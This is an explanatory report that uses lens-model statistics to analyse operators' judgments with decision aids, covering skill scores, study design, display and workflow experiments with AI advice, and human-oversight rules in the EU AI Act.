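To see how skill relates to achievement, let k be the standard deviation of the judgments divided by that of the criterion, and let b be the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations of the criterion. The operator's mean squared error, divided by the variance of the criterion, is then 1 + k² − 2·ra·k + b². Subtracting this from 1 and rearranging gives:

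skill = ra² − (ra − k)² − b²

The term (ra − k)² is the penalty for spreading the judgments too widely or too narrowly. It is zero when k equals ra, so a less accurate operator should give less extreme answers. The last term is the penalty for judging too high or too low on average.

| Operator | Achievement (ra) | Relative spread (k) | Average error (b) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average and spread | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
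| Half a standard deviation too high | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| One standard deviation too high | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Twice the correct spread | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Less accurate but cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The operator with an achievement of 0.9 and judgments one standard deviation too high does worse than someone who ignores the display and always answers with the average. The cautious operator in the last row does much better, despite an achievement of only 0.5.

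An aid's bias can pass to the operator without changing the lens parameters. If an aid's estimates are all one standard deviation too high and an unbiased operator averages them with their own, the final judgments will be half a standard deviation too high. This reduces skill by 0.25 but doesn't change achievement.

In 1990, Stewart joined the skill score to the lens equation by replacing ra with G·Re·Rs and leaving out the term with C, which is usually small. For the operator in the first worked example, the omission lowers the squared achievement from 0.41 to 0.37. Stewart and Lusk later split Re into what the sensors detect and how much of that reaches the display, and Rs into how reliably the operator reads the display and how reliably they combine the readings. An overall consistency of 0.80, for instance, might be the product of 0.90 for reading the display and 0.89 for combining the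 values the operator believes they read. To separate the two, the analyst has to ask what the operator read for each aircraft. Kirlik and Strauss say that the full version needs more data than many field studies can supply.

The skill score also gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight. *Determinants of linear judgment* raises the same objection to lens model correlations. In air defence, missing an attacker may be far worse than checking an airliner, and an officer who deliberately rates threats high as a safety margin might be doing what the commander wants. The bias term is still useful here because it measures that margin.

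Yes-or-no answers cause a different distortion, lowering the correlation even when the operator reads the display just as well. An operator with an achievement of 0.64 on a continuous rating scale would score only about 0.51 if limited to "high threat" or "low threat", assuming the ratings follow a bell curve and the operator uses each answer half the time. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* corrected for such effects and for measurement error in 31 lens model studies with 1,151 participants, because earlier meta-analyses had not done so properly.

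### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

A regression always fits some pattern, even in random numbers. On average, worthless cues explain by chance a share of the variance equal to the number of cues divided by one less than the number of cases. With four cues and 100 aircraft, that share is 4%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.20. With ten cues and 30 cases, as in Grebstein's Rorschach data, it is 34%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.59. The standard correction lowers the Re of 0.79 in the reanalysis of those data to about 0.65.

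Small samples are common in this research. In the working paper, participants made 88 judgments on average, but in the middle half of the environments they made between 25 and 91. The hybrid model needs more judgments than the ordinary lens model because it adds the aid as another cue and compares aided with unaided judgments. Analysts can reduce the problem by using fewer cues, applying the correction, or fitting the model to half the cases and testing it on the rest. Kirlik and Strauss add that an informal account of an operator's thinking is no safer than the model if it also rests on a few cases.

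In the Brunswik Society's 2017 newsletter, Harsh Aggarwal describes a Purdue University simulation that might seem to show that the model is robust. Using real data on restaurant energy use and a set of nine cues, Aggarwal simulated two kinds of judge, varied the number of cues, and fitted both linear and logistic (the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes) regressions. The standard error of achievement was close to zero in every combination, so Aggarwal concluded that the lens model is insensitive to these changes.

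This is weak support, because achievement for a given set of judgments is the same whatever regression the analyst fits. G, Rs and Re could change, and stable achievement does not show that they are stable too. If the model were insensitive to the task, it would also be less useful for studying how tasks affect judgment. Aggarwal's doctoral dissertation, *Effect of Cue Cardinality, Cue Representation and Judgment Options on Human Judgments*, reports experiments with people that found no evidence that the number of cues or their presentation affected judgment. The working paper suggests that the number of cues does matter, since G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in simpler ones.

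Even thousands of cases can mislead if they do not resemble the operator's real work, which is why Brunswik insisted on representative design. Suppose speed and altitude are equally important, but an operator uses only speed. If the two cues correlate at 0.8 in real airspace, the operator's G is 0.95. An experimenter who makes the cues independent to separate their effects will find a G of 0.71 for the same operator, and may send the operator for training they hardly need.

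In the working paper, about 62% of the laboratory environments had no correlation between cues, while none of the field environments did. The choice of setting can change general conclusions. In field studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found the link Brehmer had reported between predictability and consistency (a correlation of 0.52 between Re and Rs), but they did not find it in laboratory studies.

Gorman and Maloney write in the 2017 newsletter that skilled basketball players jumped higher, released the ball faster and shot in a higher arc when a defender was present, so measurements of undefended shots would describe a slightly different skill. In the same issue, Diehl, Wahl and Freund warn that familiar, everyday material does not by itself make a study representative. A simulator could copy the operator's console perfectly and still present far too many hostile aircraft.

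When cases are representative, correlated cues make it harder to estimate the weight of each one. The sample may also contain very few of the events that matter most. If one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, a sample of 1,000 will include only about ten hostile aircraft. An experimenter can present more of them and then weight the cases in the analysis to restore the real proportions, but operators may judge differently when they see hostile aircraft far more often than they would in practice.

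### Readings that have to agree

The lens model assumes that operators work from fallible cues. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that this no longer describes much of a pilot's work. Early pilots judged height and distance by looking outside, and their judgments were tested by correspondence, or whether they matched the world. A modern cockpit displays position and altitude so reliably that the ecological validity of the readings approaches 1, provided they are consistent with one another. The pilot's main task is then to check coherence, or whether the settings, modes and readings fit together and suit the phase of flight.

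People can misread an accurate number, as apparently happened before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots seem to have intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at a typical approach speed. But the autopilot was in a mode where the setting "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. Giving the number more or less weight would not have helped, because its meaning depended on the mode.

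A lens model can represent this rule if an analyst adds the mode as a cue and lets it change the effect of the number. But the model would still be a poor way to find the danger. Suppose crews judge their descent rate perfectly on 9,999 approaches and make this mistake on one. If normal descent rates vary with a standard deviation of 150 feet a minute, achievement is still about 0.99. Mosier notes that analytical reasoning tends to produce this pattern of frequent accuracy and an occasional very large mistake, whereas the errors of intuitive judgment follow a bell curve.

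People can also see coherence that is not there. In simulator studies by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who had shut down an engine because of a supposed fire remembered several confirming indicators that had not been present. A regression would use the values the display showed, so it would misdescribe what the pilots believed they were acting on. Kirlik and Strauss exclude memory, attention and communication between crew members from their model.

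Mosier's argument applies less to an aid that estimates hostile intent. An altimeter measures a quantity engineers can define exactly, but no sensor measures another pilot's intentions, so a probability of attack remains a fallible cue however precisely it is displayed. The operator may need both kinds of check: first whether the aid is in the right mode and has current data, then how much weight its estimate deserves. Mosier accepts that coherence is not enough even in the cockpit. When a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics in 1989, the crew had to judge the aircraft's behaviour directly. Even when every instrument agrees, a landing will still fail if a truck has stalled on the runway.

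## What follows for the design of displays, training and the order of work?

Once designers know that an aid is in the right mode and has current data, they can use the lens parameters to help identify what else to improve for each operator.

### Matching the remedy to the weakness

| What the analyst finds | What it suggests | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low environmental predictability (Re) | Better sensors or additional cues | Partly. Todd's clinicians judged IQ better when they could also read the verbal record. |
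| Low linear knowledge (G) | Training in the correct cue weights, or a display that shows them | Yes. Task information improved performance in Balzer and colleagues' experiment. |
| Low consistency (Rs) | A display that does some of the interpretation, or a formula that applies the operator's own weights | Yes for displays, in Baumgart's experiments. Karelaia and Hogarth only calculated the gain from a formula. |
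| Judgments too high or too low on average | Feedback on the size and direction of the error | Partly. Sieck and Arkes reduced overconfidence by making people work out how far to adjust. |
| A judgment that duplicates the aid's | A different role, such as deciding the cases the aid cannot | Partly. Leaving ties to people helped in Chinnis and colleagues' study when the screen was busy. |

These experiments gave everyone in a group the same remedy, rather than diagnosing each participant and choosing a remedy to match. We therefore know more about which remedies can help than about who needs each one.

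Designers can use the lens equation to estimate which improvement would raise achievement most. If C is zero, raising one factor by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the product of the other two to achievement. For an operator with a G of 0.5 and Re and Rs both at 0.9, raising G to 0.6 would add 0.081, while raising Rs to 1 would add only 0.045. Cost matters too, since a clearer display may be much cheaper than a new sensor.

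Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, applied a finer version of this diagnosis to improving forecasts. Their split of Re can keep designers from spending money on the wrong part of a system. For example, if the sensors detect an aircraft's speed accurately but the display rounds it too coarsely, a better sensor will not help.

If an operator's judgment duplicates the aid's, training them in the cue weights would make them more accurate when working alone, but would add nothing to an aid that already applies those weights perfectly. The training would still be useful if the aid broke down.

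### What to show about the advice

An aid that uses several sources of information can show one overall assessment or a separate assessment from each source. For example, an air defence aid might show one assessment of an aircraft based on its flight path and another based on its radio signals. A conflict between the two could prompt the operator to look more closely.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with used-car listings. The 240 participants, who had all bought or evaluated used cars before, decided whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. A language model had judged every listing once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the verdict based on both. Half also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group read short explanations.

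The overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photographs and specifications led to the same answer. Agreement between them therefore gave participants no information about whether the advice was correct.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
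| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw the separate verdicts accepted more advice, right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, which was just significant on a one-sided test. Neither display made people much better at telling good advice from bad. The d′ for this distinction rises only from about 0.31 in the first row of the table to about 0.38 in the last. Every group scored well below the 75% it would have reached by accepting every verdict.

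When the separate verdicts agreed, participants who saw them accepted correct advice more often (80% of the time, versus 71% without them) but rejected wrong advice less often (25% versus 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

Treating agreement as confirmation makes sense if the sources are independent. Two independent sources that are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question will be right in 90% of the cases where they agree. If one source copies the other, they always agree but are right only 75% of the time. In the car experiment, the same model produced all the verdicts, so they could share its mistakes. An air defence aid would have a similar problem if two of its estimates depended on one faulty altitude reading.

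Participants never learned the right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have used conflict as a warning if it had predicted errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability. They have not tested either idea. A designer could run the aid on recorded cases, calculate its accuracy separately for agreements and conflicts, and display both figures.

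Explanations might also lead people to follow bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI system's recommendation, and 102 of them also saw how the car's features had affected that recommendation. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the system was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

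People who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. But among people with similar views of the system's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent tended to make fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people notice bad advice but also encourage them to defer to the system.

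However, the researchers randomised only the explanations. Participants rated the system after finishing the task, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it. The direct comparison between the two groups also provides weaker evidence than the model does. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which corresponds to about 0.3 extra switches per person. A difference that small could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The evidence that explanations increased helpful switches was even weaker.

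On yes-or-no questions, a display that makes people accept more advice, whether or not it is right, will improve accuracy only if the aid is right in more than half of the cases where it and the person disagree. In the used-car experiment, the aid was right in about 69% of its disagreements with participants who saw only the overall verdict. That explains how accuracy could rise there although people were hardly better at spotting errors. The same change in behaviour would not help with a system that is right only half the time.

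Mishra and colleagues suggest that their displays did not help people spot errors because the displays described the system's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. Facts that help an operator identify the aid's likely mistakes are more useful, such as the meta-information that helped in Seong and Bisantz's aircraft task.

### When to show it

Designers sometimes ask people to make their own judgment before seeing any advice, hoping they will think harder and rely less on the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing the advice immediately. The 298 people who completed the study imagined working in a university support office and used the grades and backgrounds of 15 real students to predict whether each would graduate or drop out. The advice came from a simulated AI system that was right about 11 of the 15.

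Judging before seeing the advice made people more likely to accept it when it was wrong (p = 0.001). The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high, enough to raise a 50% acceptance rate to about 61%. Their initial judgments were right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the system's. People who judged first took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for those who didn't, or about ten extra seconds per student.

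Spillner and colleagues guess that people who had already spent time on a case may have been more open to the advice. Their result depends on only four wrong recommendations, which were the same for everyone, and the decisions had no real consequences. Earlier studies they cite found the opposite. Veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with an AI system less often, and Buçinca and colleagues found that judging first reduced overreliance. A designer therefore can't assume that changing the order of work will protect operators from bad advice.

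Recording an operator's judgment before showing the advice is still useful for measuring how much the advice changes that judgment. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends doing this when time allows, to detect automation bias. Spillner and colleagues also suggest using it to study how people and a system complement each other, though showing advice immediately may suit everyday work better.

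An organisation could ask for first judgments throughout training, but only in a random tenth of live cases. If each took ten extra seconds, this would add an average of one second per live case. The organisation could also train people on cases where the aid fails, since EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

### Who combines the judgments

First judgments also make it possible to take the task of combining them away from the operator. A fixed rule for doing this was more accurate than people with advice in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, but it makes demands on how an organisation works:

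- Everyone has to commit to a judgment before seeing the aid's answer or a colleague's.
- The people and the aid have to answer the same question in the same form.
- A weighted average requires past cases with known outcomes, from which an analyst can calculate the weights. The analyst has to repeat this when the aid changes.
- A tie-breaking rule needs no weights, but it does need a second qualified person.

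EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which one person reviews another's decision, from parallel checks, in which two people judge the same case at the same time without seeing each other's answers. It considers parallel checks suitable for fast work such as air traffic control, because neither judgment can influence the other.

Suppose each judgment takes 20 seconds and an operator disagrees with the aid on a third of the aircraft. If a second person judges only the disputed aircraft, to break the tie, labour averages about 27 seconds per aircraft, but each disputed aircraft takes 40 seconds to resolve. If two people judge every aircraft in parallel, labour rises to 40 seconds per aircraft, but every answer is ready after 20. A majority vote between the two people and the aid gives the same result as the tie-breaking rule, so the only benefit of the extra labour is speed.

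Responsibility is harder to assign under a majority vote, because the aid and a colleague can outvote an operator who was right. Someone has to be accountable for choosing the voting rule, and the organisation has to keep a record of each judgment so that investigators can trace a mistake to a person, the aid or the rule. The EDPS warns against making operators scapegoats for failures that began with bad design, unclear procedures or too many alerts. As one safeguard, Matschak and colleagues propose a message telling users that they have the final say, but this would be false if the vote were binding.

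Operators also need a way to stop the rule when they know something it does not cover, such as a radio call from an airliner in distress. But if they can reverse any result they disagree with, the combined judgment becomes only advice, and they may use it as badly as they used the aid's advice. One compromise is to allow reversals only for specified reasons and check afterwards whether the reversals improved the decisions.

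### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. A merging rule whose result nobody could reverse would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

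These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates, which also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

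For most systems already in use by then, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not govern an air defence aid. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, existing authorities and procedures remain in charge of civil aviation, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules.

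For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If their errors are unrelated and each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, both will confirm only 4% of them. Requiring both to agree also means missing more true matches. If each confirms 90% of these, both will confirm 81%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

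Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning to check carefully did not help participants in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overworked operator may accept wrong advice even from a well-designed system.

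The 2025 EDPS report describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The table groups most of them and compares them with what must be true, in terms of the lens model and related methods, for an operator to add information.

| Mistaken assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | The system can detect the cases it is likely to get wrong |
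| Automation does not influence human judgment | Part of the operator's judgment comes from somewhere other than the aid |
| People and machines work better together | The operator has valid information that the aid lacks, or makes different errors |
| Explanations improve oversight | The operator can tell wrong advice from right advice |
| Operators have the authority and the controls to intervene | A correct objection changes the outcome in time |
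| Operators know what to do and are able to do it | The operator uses the cues well and consistently, even under pressure |
| Operators have suitable intentions | The operator is judging the thing that oversight is meant to protect |

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The operator needs a means of intervening, relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. An operator could meet all four conditions and still add nothing if their judgment duplicated the aid's. Oversight would then protect only against breakdowns, and the operator would need some way to recognise a breakdown.

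The conditions about authority and intentions are not part of the lens model, but they can make a good judgment useless. In Poland, employment advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but heavy workloads made this difficult and some managers discouraged or prohibited it. In a European Commission study with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests first, and someone who judges those interests accurately may still judge fairness poorly.

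Attention can also fade when failures are rare. Airport security staff practise with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then shows them whether they noticed. An organisation could simulate an aid's errors in the same way, provided that an operator's response could not cause a real action.

A high rate of agreement with a system does not prove that its overseers simply defer to it. EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Having officers record their own judgments before seeing the recommendation in a sample of cases would help to show whether they deferred to the system or reached the same conclusions themselves. To find out whether the officers improved on the system, an auditor would also need to know how the cases turned out, especially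 the 5% in which they overruled it.
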